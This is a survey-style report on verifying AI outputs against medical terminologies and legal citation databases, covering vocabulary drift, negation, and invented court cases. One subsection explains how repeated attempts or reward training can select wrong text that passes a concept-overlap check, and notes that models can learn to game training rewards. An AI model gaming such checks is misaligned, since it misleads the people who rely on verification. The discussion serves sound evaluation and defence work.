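A name can also change while its code stays valid. In July 2026 SNOMED International withdrew descriptions containing the word "(clinical)" from 44 disorders. One was "Histiocytic sarcoma (clinical)", which had been the preferred term for concept 109988003. If a model writes the old name beside the right code, a label comparison will now wrongly report an error.

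SNOMED CT limited names to 255 characters until its July 2026 release, which raised the limit to 4,096. If a program still cuts off longer names at 255 characters, correct labels will no longer match them.

Other concepts keep their codes and names but move to another part of the hierarchy. When SNOMED International retired 19 concepts in the "Pathogeneses" branch, it moved "Reactive" and "Immune" to a new parent. Such moves can change which codes count as near misses and which broader concept software falls back to.

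Definitions change as well. SNOMED International's *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications* schedule a revision of "Neuroendocrine neoplasm" and its subtypes for December 2026, to match the latest World Health Organization classification of these tumours. Anyone interpreting a note coded before the revision may then need to use the older definition.

MedDRA's editors can promote a lowest level term to a preferred term, or demote a preferred term. The FDA warns that these changes may alter search results in FDALabel, its tool for searching drug labels, even if the labels stay the same.

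### How drift affects lists and test scores

*Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* gives a rough idea of how quickly a list can go out of date. The FDA's lists for 104 medical topics used MedDRA versions up to 26.0, from March 2023. The SafeTerm researchers removed 692 entries that were not valid preferred terms in version 28.1, from September 2025. These entries came from 85 of the lists, with a median of four per affected list.

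Drift explains only part of this. Most of the removed entries were lowest level terms, such as "Loose stools", or were not preferred terms for some other reason. The 692 is therefore an upper limit on the number of entries that went out of date.

Drift can also distort measures of a model's accuracy. Douglas removed retired terms from his linker's candidates, as MedDRA's guidelines recommend, and found that the linker retrieved fewer of the expected answers. This is probably because some of those answers were retired terms themselves. A linker that follows the current guidelines can therefore score lower than one that doesn't.

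Replacing a vocabulary entirely can have a much larger effect. In Yu's test of Hybrid-Code, for example, most of the available conversions from ICD-9 to ICD-10 were inexact.

### When the model and the checker use different releases

A language model is trained on text written over many years, so it may have learned codes from several releases. The checker may also be out of date. The National Library of Medicine's *Changes in the March 2026 US Edition release* (2026) explains that this edition of SNOMED CT contains the international content from January and 114 new American concepts.

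Suppose a research database requires codes from the July 2026 International Edition, but the checker still uses the March US edition. Two real codes show what can go wrong:

| Model's output | Checker's verdict | Status in July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1399113006, Has additive | Does not exist | New | False alarm |
| 309794002, Finding of body product | Valid | Retired | Miss |

Updating the checker to the July edition fixes both errors. But if the model still uses older names, the update creates the false alarm on "Histiocytic sarcoma (clinical)". The developer could avoid this by keeping withdrawn names in a separate list and reporting them as "old name, valid code".

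A checker built on a combined vocabulary can be further out of date. The first UMLS release of 2024 contained MedDRA 26.1, which the National Library of Medicine dates to September 2023. A checker using that release would lack any term that MedDRA added in March 2024 and would treat it as invented.

Looking up a code in several releases can separate these cases. If the code is missing from the checker's release but present in a newer one, it is probably new. If it appears only in older releases, it is retired. A code that appears in none of them is much more likely to be invented, although it could come from a national extension.

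### Version pinning

Version pinning means fixing the exact release that a check uses and recording it with each result. The *SNOMED CT-AU 31 July 2026 release note* (2026), from Australia's National Clinical Terminology Service, gives a standard string to attach to every code from that release. The string contains a number for the Australian edition and the date 20260731, so another person can repeat the lookup with the same files.

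The date is important because a version number may not identify the release. The special COVID-19 release of April 2020 was also numbered MedDRA 23.0, so two people could both use "version 23.0" and get different answers.

Everyone who exchanges the data also needs to know which version applies. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007, updated March 2026) tells organisations that exchange drug safety reports to coordinate the date they switch versions.

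Old releases remain useful after the switch, because a reviewer may need to check a record against the vocabulary its author used. For example, Veeva's commercial drug safety system supports nine versions of a Japanese drug dictionary, dating from March 2021 to April 2026 (*Safety Central Dictionary Updates*).

If a check translates between vocabularies, the developer has to pin the versions of both vocabularies and of the map between them. SNOMED International's 2025 map links the January 2025 edition of SNOMED CT to MedDRA 27.1, from September 2024. The next update added or changed 99 records in the MedDRA-to-SNOMED CT direction and retired 19, according to SNOMED International's *Traceability matrix* (2026).

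Pinning a vocabulary to one version makes a result repeatable but doesn't keep it current. If a developer uses the pinned vocabulary as a training reward, the model may learn to avoid correct terms added later.

### Replacing retired codes

A replacement table lists retired codes with their successors. SNOMED CT records these links as historical associations. Some point to a concept with the same meaning, while others give only possible equivalents. The 11 "awaiting" concepts have no successor.

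A developer can use such a table as follows:

1. Check the code in the release that its author used. This shows whether the code was valid at the time.
2. Look it up in the release that the task requires.
3. If it is retired and has one successor with the same meaning, replace it and keep the original code in the record.
4. If it has several possible successors or none, send it to someone who can read the source text.

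In the last case, automatically replacing an outdated code could produce a current one that is wrong for the patient, and an existence check would not catch the error.

The maintainers provide tools for finding these changes. ICH's MedDRA Version Analysis Tool compares any two versions, even years apart. SNOMED International's *International Edition Concept Inactivation Reports* list the concepts retired each month. SNOMED International's *How does the GPS differ from the first release in 2019?* describes a smaller file for simple lookups, the Global Patient Set. Since 2026 it has covered every concept in the International Edition, with its identifier, fully specified name, preferred term and status. These fields are enough to detect invented and retired codes, but a label comparison would also need the other synonyms from the full release.

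## Paraphrase, negation and deliberate evasion

Even with a complete and current vocabulary, a check can give the wrong verdict because of an output's wording. A sound check needs two properties:

- Robustness: the verdict stays the same when only the wording changes.
- Discrimination: the verdict changes when a correct statement becomes a wrong one.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReEvalMed* that scores comparing AI-written radiology reports with a reference report should tolerate harmless rewording but penalize serious errors. Changing "new left retrocardiac opacity" to "new opacity behind the heart on the left side" shouldn't affect the score, but changing a mass from 3 cm to 8 cm should lower it sharply. They found that existing scores penalized harmless changes too much and often missed serious ones.

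A program can be perfectly robust to rewording by accepting everything, or catch every change in meaning by rejecting any departure from the reference wording. A developer therefore has to test both properties together, with several rewordings and several false versions of each statement.

Requiring a model to judge a true statement and all its false versions correctly is a much stricter test than averaging its accuracy over individual statements. In *BioNLI* (2022), language models judged true biomedical statements and altered, false versions of them. Their overall accuracy was reasonable, but they never judged every statement in a group correctly.

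The test items also need checking. In *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), a language model inserted errors into radiology reports, and a clinician found that some were not errors. One supposed "negation" error only changed "in comparison with" to "compared with".

### When only the wording changes

A robust check should treat the two versions in each row as equivalent:

| Type of change | One version | Another version |
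|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Heart attack | Myocardial infarction |
| Brand name | Acetaminophen | Tylenol |
| Abbreviation | Shortness of breath | SOB |
| Lay phrase | Paraesthesia | Pins and needles |
| Misspelling | Zofran | Zorfan |

*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced RABBITS, the best-known test of brand names, which replaces generic drug names with brand names in medical exam questions. It tests the models answering the questions rather than software that checks their answers. Accuracy fell by 4% on average, and Llama-3-70B's fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. Yet the larger models could match over 97% of the brand and generic name pairs when asked directly. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised some of the original questions, so part of the drop may have little to do with drug names.

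A lookup in RxNorm avoids this problem if it lists both names, because RxNorm records which brands contain which ingredient. In *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights* (2025), comparing words with a drug database gave more consistent results across different doctors' notes than two small language models. But a check that uses a language model as its linker or judge could share the weakness that RABBITS revealed.

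Abbreviations are harder. *Bridging Lexical Divergence* (2026) gives the example of "EGFR", which looks nothing like "epidermal growth factor receptor". Written "eGFR", the same letters stand for a measure of kidney function. In *Efficient Biomedical Entity Linking* (2024), the software left some abbreviations unexpanded. The right concept was then often missing from the list of candidates, a problem that better ranking can't fix.

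*ACE-ICD* (2025) trains a coding model to be robust to abbreviations. A language model expands the abbreviations in a clinical note, and the coding model learns to assign the same codes to both versions. This made the coding more accurate, but it depends on the language model expanding each abbreviation correctly.

Misspellings can do a lot of damage when software has to find the medical terms in running text. *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (2021) measured how much performance fell on altered text, before and after training on similar alterations:

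| Alteration | Loss without such training | Loss with such training |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard errors | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| Swapped letters | 46.3% | 15.8% |
| Synonyms | 31.3% | 0.8% |

The systems predate today's language models, so the size of the losses may not apply now. Training on altered text almost eliminated the loss from synonyms but left a substantial loss from typing errors.

*A Lightweight Neural Model for Biomedical Entity Linking* (2020) reports a far smaller effect. With a typo rate of 90%, its linker's accuracy fell by only 1.5%. The effect was probably smaller because this linker received the names on their own and only had to match them to a vocabulary. Finding a misspelled term in a sentence seems harder than matching it afterwards. Even a check that finds terms reliably may overlook a misspelling. GSK's drug-name check, for example, could miss one when the correct spelling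 appeared elsewhere in the translation.

Language models have an advantage over dictionaries with lay phrases because they have learned from forums and health articles as well as textbooks. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) reports that clinicians saw a model turn "pins and needles in my arms" into paraesthesia. This is an anecdote, and the AskaPatient results give a better idea of how often linkers fail on patients' wording.

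### When the meaning changes but the concepts don't

"Give heparin" and "do not give heparin" both contain the single concept heparin. If one is the reference and the other is the model's answer, their concept overlap is

2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1

This is a perfect score for the opposite instruction. Other changes in meaning have the same effect if the linker looks only for drugs and conditions:

| What changes | Reference | Wrong output | Overlap |
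|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Give heparin | Do not give heparin | 1 |
| Roles | Sepsis caused the kidney failure | Kidney failure caused the sepsis | 1 |
| Dose | Heparin, 5,000 units | Heparin, 50,000 units | 1 |
| Patient | Her mother had a stroke | She had a stroke | 1 |
| Time | She had a stroke in 2015 | She had a stroke today | 1 |

Some vocabularies have separate entries for context, such as the ICD-10-CM code for a family history of stroke (Z82.3). A check that compares codes could then tell a patient's stroke from her mother's, but only if the software that assigns the codes interprets the whole phrase.

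Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, come closest to testing concept overlap on such errors. They work for Suki AI, whose software drafts notes from doctor-patient conversations. They planted 11 types of defect, one at a time, in a public set of 40 notes and compared each altered note with the original. One measure, an F1 score for medical terms, doses and laboratory values, is similar to concept overlap. Neither this score nor the standard measures of text similarity changed by more than 0.037.

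Some of the defects are statements placed in the wrong section of the note, which a set of concepts can't show. A single error also changes the overlap score less in a longer note. If a note contains 50 concepts and the model replaces one, the overlap is still 2 × 49 / (50 + 50) = 0.98. Listing the terms that differ, instead of reporting one score, would at least make the replacement visible.

### Adding negation and context to the comparison

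Software can distinguish the two instructions in the heparin example by attaching a label to each concept before comparing the texts. The reference then contains (heparin, give) and the output contains (heparin, do not give). The pairs don't match, so the overlap falls from 1 to 0.

The oldest negation detectors use fixed rules. NegEx, for instance, searches for words such as "no" and "denies" and determines which nearby terms they negate. Newer detectors are trained models that use the surrounding text and can also recognise conditions that are only possible or that a relative has.

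These labels matter often. In a widely used test set of hospital notes called i2b2, only 68% of the 12,592 labelled mentions refer to a condition that the patient definitely has. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, used this set to compare detectors. The scores below run from 0 to 1:

| Detector | Absent | Possible | Someone else's | Time for 100 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
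| NegEx | 0.897 | – | – | 1 second |
| GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.692 | 0.805 | Not given |
| BioBERT classifier | 0.972 | 0.787 | 0.913 | 5 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.975 | 0.759 | 0.943 | 294 seconds |

The fine-tuned Llama model needed a graphics processor, while the other models' times are for an ordinary processor, so the small BioBERT classifier nearly matches Llama's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells such detectors. They trained their own models on i2b2 notes but gave GPT-4o only a prompt. The BioBERT classifier scored just 0.59 on conditional statements such as "short of breath with one flight of stairs".

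Detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar text. In *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports*, Su, Babore and Kahn (2024) tested two existing detectors on 2,800 terms without training them further. The rule-based medspaCy labelled 884 terms as negated, 569 of them wrongly. CAN-BERT, a trained model, labelled 405 as negated, 94 of them wrongly. Both found about 79% of the terms that were negated. The researchers counted phrases such as "no clear pneumothorax" as not negated, which may explain some of medspaCy's errors.

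As with linking, a comparison needs the right label in both texts. CAN-BERT labelled 93.6% of terms correctly, so if its errors were independent, it would label both copies of a term correctly 88% of the time (0.936²). For medspaCy, the figure would be 59%.

Training on local reports gives much better results. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, trained small models on 4,200 radiology reports and reached F1 scores of 0.982 to 0.985. GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.974 with only ten examples, at about $0.018 per report. The test covered a short list of keywords such as "fracture" and "tumor", and all the reports came from three branches of one hospital.

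All three studies tested statements about findings and conditions, so they don't show how well a detector would handle an instruction such as "do not give heparin". Wrong doses still need to be checked separately by comparing numbers, and reversed roles by searching for triples.

Labels help only if later steps use them. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that a patient denies chest pain, has a sister who had a heart attack at 45, and may be prescribed a statin later. Stinard's system stored a label with every such fact and used the facts to answer questions about patients. Storing the labels did not by itself improve overall accuracy. Accuracy improved when software also used the labels to select facts suited to the question, such as only current conditions for a question about the patient's current state.

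### Text chosen to pass the check

The rewording described so far is accidental, such as a typing error or a doctor writing "SOB" to save time. In deliberate evasion, a person or process tries several versions and keeps one that passes the check.

Selection makes a low miss rate much less reassuring. Suppose a check misses a wrong output with probability *m*, independently for each version. If a writer can try *k* wrong versions, the chance that at least one passes is

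1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

With a miss rate of 5%, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 5% for one attempt, 19% for four and 64% for twenty. Attempts can be selected this way without anyone intending it, as when a system sends failed drafts back to a model until one passes. Training with a reward makes the same kind of selection, as the advantage of naming two drugs showed.

No published study appears to have attacked a vocabulary-based checker directly. Tanna and Jindal leave such a test of their overlap reward to future work. The closest evidence concerns other automatic checks. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found signs that superficial features of a summary affect its factuality score. The researchers then tested whether adding phrases with no factual content could raise scores.

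Such phrases should have little effect on concept overlap, because text without medical terms adds no concepts. But a writer who knows that overlap ignores negation, roles and doses needs few attempts to evade the check, since any false statement with the expected concepts will pass.

In *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) altered text with spelling errors and medical synonyms, and the accuracy of biomedical language models dropped significantly. *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (2021) reports substantial improvements after training on altered examples. But this training protects mainly against the kinds of alteration it includes, and someone trying to evade a check can look for another kind.

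### Defences and their costs

A second linker may recognise wording that the first one misses. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, combining UMLS matching with a direct search for words worked better than either method alone.

If a check flags an output whenever either linker finds a problem, it will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Suppose a check using either linker alone misses 20% of wrong outputs and flags 5% of correct ones. If the linkers' errors are independent, using both cuts misses to 4% but nearly doubles false alarms, to 9.75%. Using both also means running and updating two programs. If neither linker detects negation, "do not give heparin" still passes.

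**Sending unmatched text to a person.** This can catch invented and misspelled names, but the reviewer may have to read many correct ones. Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested it on 1,922 drug names from nursing home records, of which 765 were misspelled. None of the names had been in the training data. The counts below are calculated from their published rates:

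| Method | Misspellings caught | Misspellings missed | Correct names flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary lookup | 762 | 3 | About 806 |
| CharBERTDrug, a trained model | 595 | 170 | About 350 |

The dictionary flagged about 70% of the correct names, many of them brand names such as Veozah. At 30 seconds per name, a reviewer would need about 13 hours to check the dictionary's flags and 8 hours to check the model's. Ordinary records should produce fewer flags, because the researchers chose names that were missing from the dictionary and included many misspellings. Human review of unmatched text doesn't help with negation or a wrong dose, because every term in the sentence may match.

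A developer can require structured output, with separate fields for the drug, action, dose, patient and date. Software can then compare "give" with "withhold", or 5,000 with 50,000, without interpreting a sentence. However, someone has to design the fields, and anything that doesn't fit them is lost. Existing formats may not have the right fields. Stinard points out that OMOP leaves negated conditions out of its main conditions table. The model can also fill in the form correctly but write something different in the accompanying text, so the safest approach is to generate the text from the fields.

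A language model can act as a judge, reading the source and the output together to look for errors that a list of concepts can't show. In Gupta and colleagues' test, judges that each looked for one type of defect had a median recall of 0.95. Narrow questions were important because, when the researchers asked one broad question about misplaced text, the judge found every planted defect but also flagged 70% of the original notes.

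Replacing the broad question with four narrow ones raised the cost from $5.90 to $24.71 per 1,000 notes. The narrow questions were better at locating the problem but worse for deciding whether a note needed attention. Planted defects are easier to find than real ones. The same judges had a precision of only 0.24 and a recall of 0.13 against clinicians' own labels for misplaced text, partly because clinicians often meant something broader than a single misplaced sentence.

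A judge may also have less knowledge of drugs than its answers suggest. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that the language model Olmo 3 showed little sign of specific knowledge of 51% to 59% of the drugs tested. For another 12% to 18%, it seemed to rely on parts of the name, such as the ending "-pril". A judge that did this might accept a claim that is true of most drugs in a class but false of the one in question.

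Models may also go along with a false premise in the text. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o received 50 requests to warn people about a brand-name drug and recommend its generic equivalent instead, as if they were different drugs. GPT-4o complied every time, although it could match the names. When the prompt allowed it to refuse and told it to recall how the names were related first, it refused 94% of the requests and explained why. The test had a 2024 model write text rather than judge it, but the result suggests a simple precaution. Software can look up the drug names in RxNorm and give the judge the result before it reads the claim.

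## Checking statutes and case citations

Lawyers cite their sources by number, so software can look up a legal citation much as it looks up a medical code. For example, *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established a right to same-sex marriage in the United States, has the citation 576 U.S. 644. The decision begins on page 644 of volume 576 of the *United States Reports*, the Supreme Court's official reporter (a published series of decisions).

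### Legal identifiers

Several kinds of number do the work of a concept identifier in law:

| Type | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter citation | 576 U.S. 644 | Volume, reporter and first page |
| Neutral citation | [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin) | Judgment 2778 of 2026, High Court of England and Wales, Administrative Court |
| Section of a code | 28 U.S.C. § 2254(d) | Title 28 of the United States Code, section 2254, subsection (d) |
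| Database number | 2019 WL 1396975 | A document in Westlaw, a commercial legal database |

Courts issue neutral citations, which don't depend on any publisher. The one in the table belongs to a judgment about a crown prosecutor who had cited an invented case. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a report that the *Guardian* understands the invented case came from an AI response to an internet search. For statutes, the counterpart of a vocabulary release is an official register, which gives the wording of each section on a particular date.

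Software can recognise legal citations by their form, without a trained linker. But a decision that appears in two reporters has two citations, and two short decisions on the same page share one. Reporter citations also have no check digit, so an invented one may match a real case by chance.

### Looking up a citation

The Free Law Project is an American non-profit that runs CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* documents a service that checks the case citations in a text of up to 64,000 characters, or about 50 pages:

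1. A program called Eyecite finds each citation and separates the volume, reporter and page.
2. The service converts the reporter's name to its standard form, so "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644".
3. It searches CourtListener's 18.1 million citations.
4. It returns a status code and any matching decisions.

The documentation gives an example of each main result:

| Citation | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
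| 576 US 644 | 200, found | It matches *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| 1 U.S. 200 | 404, not found | The form is valid, but no decision matches |
| 33 Umbrella 422 | 400, bad request | No reporter has this name |
| 1 H. 150 | 300, multiple choices | "H." can mean three reporters, and two have a case at that page |

Free Law Project's *Our New Citation Finder* (2015) describes a tool that used the same 404 and 300 codes before chatbots, when people were the likely source of errors.

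The service doesn't look up statutes, law journals, or the short forms "id." and "supra", which refer back to an earlier citation. It also checks at most 250 citations per request and marks the rest with status 429. A developer who flags only citations with status 404 would let those unchecked citations pass.

A 404 from CourtListener doesn't prove that a case is invented, because the database is incomplete. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested models that could search CourtListener, and 132 correct citations in the test set were missing from the database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as false. GPT-5 flagged 25%, partly because it searched elsewhere and confirmed 40 of the 132. Treating a missing record as proof of invention relies on the closed-world assumption, which causes the same false alarms in medical knowledge graphs.

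The size of this problem depends on the country. In Canada, the free database CanLII has nearly all court decisions since 2001, so a failed search for a recent case is strong evidence that the case was invented. Many American decisions are easy to find only in paid databases, which people who represent themselves in court usually can't use.

### One citation, four errors

*Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, 505 U.S. 833, is a 1992 decision in which the Supreme Court barred states from placing an "undue burden" on abortion before a fetus is viable. The court overruled it in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Small changes to a sentence that cites *Casey* produce four different errors:

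| Model's output | Error | Result of a lookup |
|---|---|---|
| States may not unduly burden abortion. *Casey*, 505 U.S. 9833 | No such authority | Not found |
| States may not unduly burden abortion. *Casey*, 576 U.S. 644 | The citation points to another case | Found, but the name is *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| Police must tell suspects of their right to silence. *Casey*, 505 U.S. 833 | The case doesn't support the claim | Found, and the name matches |
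| States may not unduly burden abortion. *Casey*, 505 U.S. 833 | The case is no longer good law | Found, and the name matches |

A lookup catches a citation that doesn't exist, but it catches a real citation attached to the wrong case name only if software also compares the names. An existence check for medical codes has to compare labels for the same reason. Liu and colleagues give an example from a Pennsylvania court, where a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as 2019 WL 1396975, a number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

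Someone has to read *Casey* to catch the third error. Catching the fourth requires a citator, a service that records how later decisions have treated a case. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that commercial citators come with paid research subscriptions. The Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare.

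### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* summarises the court's order of June 2023, in which Judge P. Kevin Castel found "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". He imposed a $5,000 penalty and made the lawyers write to every judge named as an author of the false opinions.

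Case citations have to be checked against a source outside the model because ChatGPT could supply the full text of a case it had invented, but it couldn't add that case to a law reporter.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinations in legal filings. It had 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. About two thirds are American, partly because American court records are easier to obtain. A British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

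The database counts only what courts noticed and wrote about, so it can't show what share of all filings contain invented citations. Charlotin thinks the number is small, "all things considered".

The number of new cases also seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, but some of the fall may come from late recording. Vaquill found 2,184 cases in the database on 12 October, so the database gained 150 in the next six weeks. That is more than the 117 it lists for the quarter so far, which suggests that some additions were older decisions. The recent figures may therefore still rise.

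Newer models weren't always better in a controlled test. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.2% for the best GPT-4o release in 2024, and 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. A citation counted as false if no such case existed or if it belonged to a case with another name, so these rates leave out real cases that don't support the claim they're cited for. The test included no models from 2026, so it doesn't contradict Charlotin's explanation.

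### How often legal research tools are wrong

Legal publishers sell tools that search the publishers' own databases before answering. LexisNexis advertised one such tool as providing "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is true only in the sense that the links open real documents. The claim would also be true of a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even when the case was irrelevant.

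The researchers asked three such tools 202 legal questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Incomplete answers included refusals and answers without citations.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinations involving inapplicable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
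| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 38% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 23% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% |

"Inapplicable authority" means a real source from the wrong jurisdiction, court or statute, or one that a later decision has overruled. It contributed to errors in about 6% to 8% of all answers (the product of the last two columns).

The full share of answers that cite real sources that don't support them is probably higher, because the tools also misread sources that did apply. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided. The researchers list such reasoning errors as a separate cause, present in 61% of that tool's hallucinations. The causes overlap, so their percentages can't be added.

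These rates come from deliberately difficult questions and from products that have since changed. They are still useful evidence about lookups, because most of the errors came from tools with direct access to the right kind of database.

### Checking whether a case supports the claim

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether language models can judge if a cited source supports a claim, which a lookup does not check. Each model received a paragraph from a legal document and the text of the source it cited. To create errors, Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one or changed only the page number. For the page-number errors, the model saw only the text of the wrong page.

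The table shows results for citations in court opinions:

| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Correct citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

The models often accepted a cited page because it discussed the same topic as the claim, even when it didn't support the claim. When told to verify that the page supported the claim, they caught more of these errors, by 10 to 28 percentage points, but also raised more false alarms.

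At the rates above, if 50 of 1,000 citations pointed to the wrong page, Opus 4.6 would catch 18 of the errors and flag 39 correct citations, while GPT-5.4 would catch 30 and flag 124. About a third of Opus 4.6's flags and a fifth of GPT-5.4's would be real errors.

Some of the planted errors may not have been errors, because a neighbouring page can support the same claim. A model that accepted such a citation would lose a point unfairly. When three legal analysts checked a small sample of the court-opinion citations, their judgements matched the expected labels 88% of the time.

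Liu and colleagues set a harder task by making the system find the sources itself. They planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and added 300 statements that language models had written about cases. GPT-5 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could both search CourtListener and the web.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5 with search | 41% | 84% |
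| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76% | 63% |

With search, GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated holdings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so the evidence was often unavailable. The 83% may overstate the system's ability, because 258 of the 300 statements written by models were false, and flagging all of them would be right 86% of the time.

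The checking also found more than ten citation mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, all of which predate ChatGPT.

### Overruled and amended law

An overruled court decision keeps its citation permanently and, unlike a retired SNOMED CT concept, has no inactive flag. The overruling is recorded in a separate document. For example, when the Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in *Dobbs*, the text at *Casey*'s citation, 505 U.S. 833, did not change.

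Citators connect the two, but a warning attached to a whole case can be too broad. Westlaw's red flag means a case is no longer good law on at least one point. The case may still be good law on the point a model cites it for, so rejecting every flagged case would reject some valid citations.

Citators can also miss overruled law if the model cites it indirectly. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion rules, it gave the overruled "undue burden" test from *Casey*. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that described the old test but that no court had overturned, and the citator gave *Reynolds* a positive symbol. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases, so there was nothing to look up.

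A section of a statute can keep its number while its wording changes. Congress amended the US False Claims Act, for instance, to make the time limit for retaliation claims clearer. A model that learned the old limit could cite the right section and still give the wrong deadline. Courts can also strike down a statute. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land as still in force and cited *Byrd v. State*, the decision that had struck it down.

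The correct answer to a legal question can change within weeks. The legal research tool Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern states. Magesh and colleagues marked this wrong because the circuit's appeals court had found the federal ban on possession unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024 in *United States v. Rahimi*. The tool's answer would now be much closer to the law, although it contradicted the article the tool cited.

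A legal check needs the jurisdiction and the relevant date as well as the citation, because legal rules can differ between states and change over time. Judges can also disagree about what a rule means. Medical codes depend on dates and countries too, but SNOMED CT's definitions are meant to hold for every patient.

With that information, software could reject some claims without interpreting any text. Westlaw's tool generated a claim that a Nebraska court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which is impossible. A simple table listing the courts that each court can overrule would catch this error, just as SNOMED CT's rules catch relations between the wrong kinds of concept.

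### Citations as a training reward

Statute numbers also make convenient rewards. Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, gave models a question and about ten sections of Thai law that a search had found. The citation reward had three parts:

- up to 1 point for the correct format
- 0.5 points if every cited section was among those supplied
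- up to 1 point for the F1 score between the cited sections and the correct ones

Each part counted only if the answer passed the earlier ones. A further reward measured how similar the answer was to a reference answer. Results on Thai commercial law were as follows, with coverage showing how much of the reference answer the model included:

| Model | Citation F1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.59 |
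| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the rewards | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The small model matched GPT-4o on citations but not on the content of its answers. The existence check used only the supplied sections, not the whole legal code, so a model that correctly cited a section from memory would lose points if the search had missed it. Like concept overlap, the F1 part can reward a model for hedging between two sections.

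*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that includes a reward for citing authentic Chinese statutes. This is one of six extra rewards, used one at a time alongside a main reward for correct answers. Extra rewards can lose their effect during training, or the model can learn to game them, so the researchers use each one only temporarily. When scores on separate test cases stop improving, software drops the current extra reward and restores the best earlier version of the model.

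Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score for applying the right statutes from 0.315 to 0.667, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.689. Reinforcement learning therefore added little, and authentic citations were only one part of that stage.

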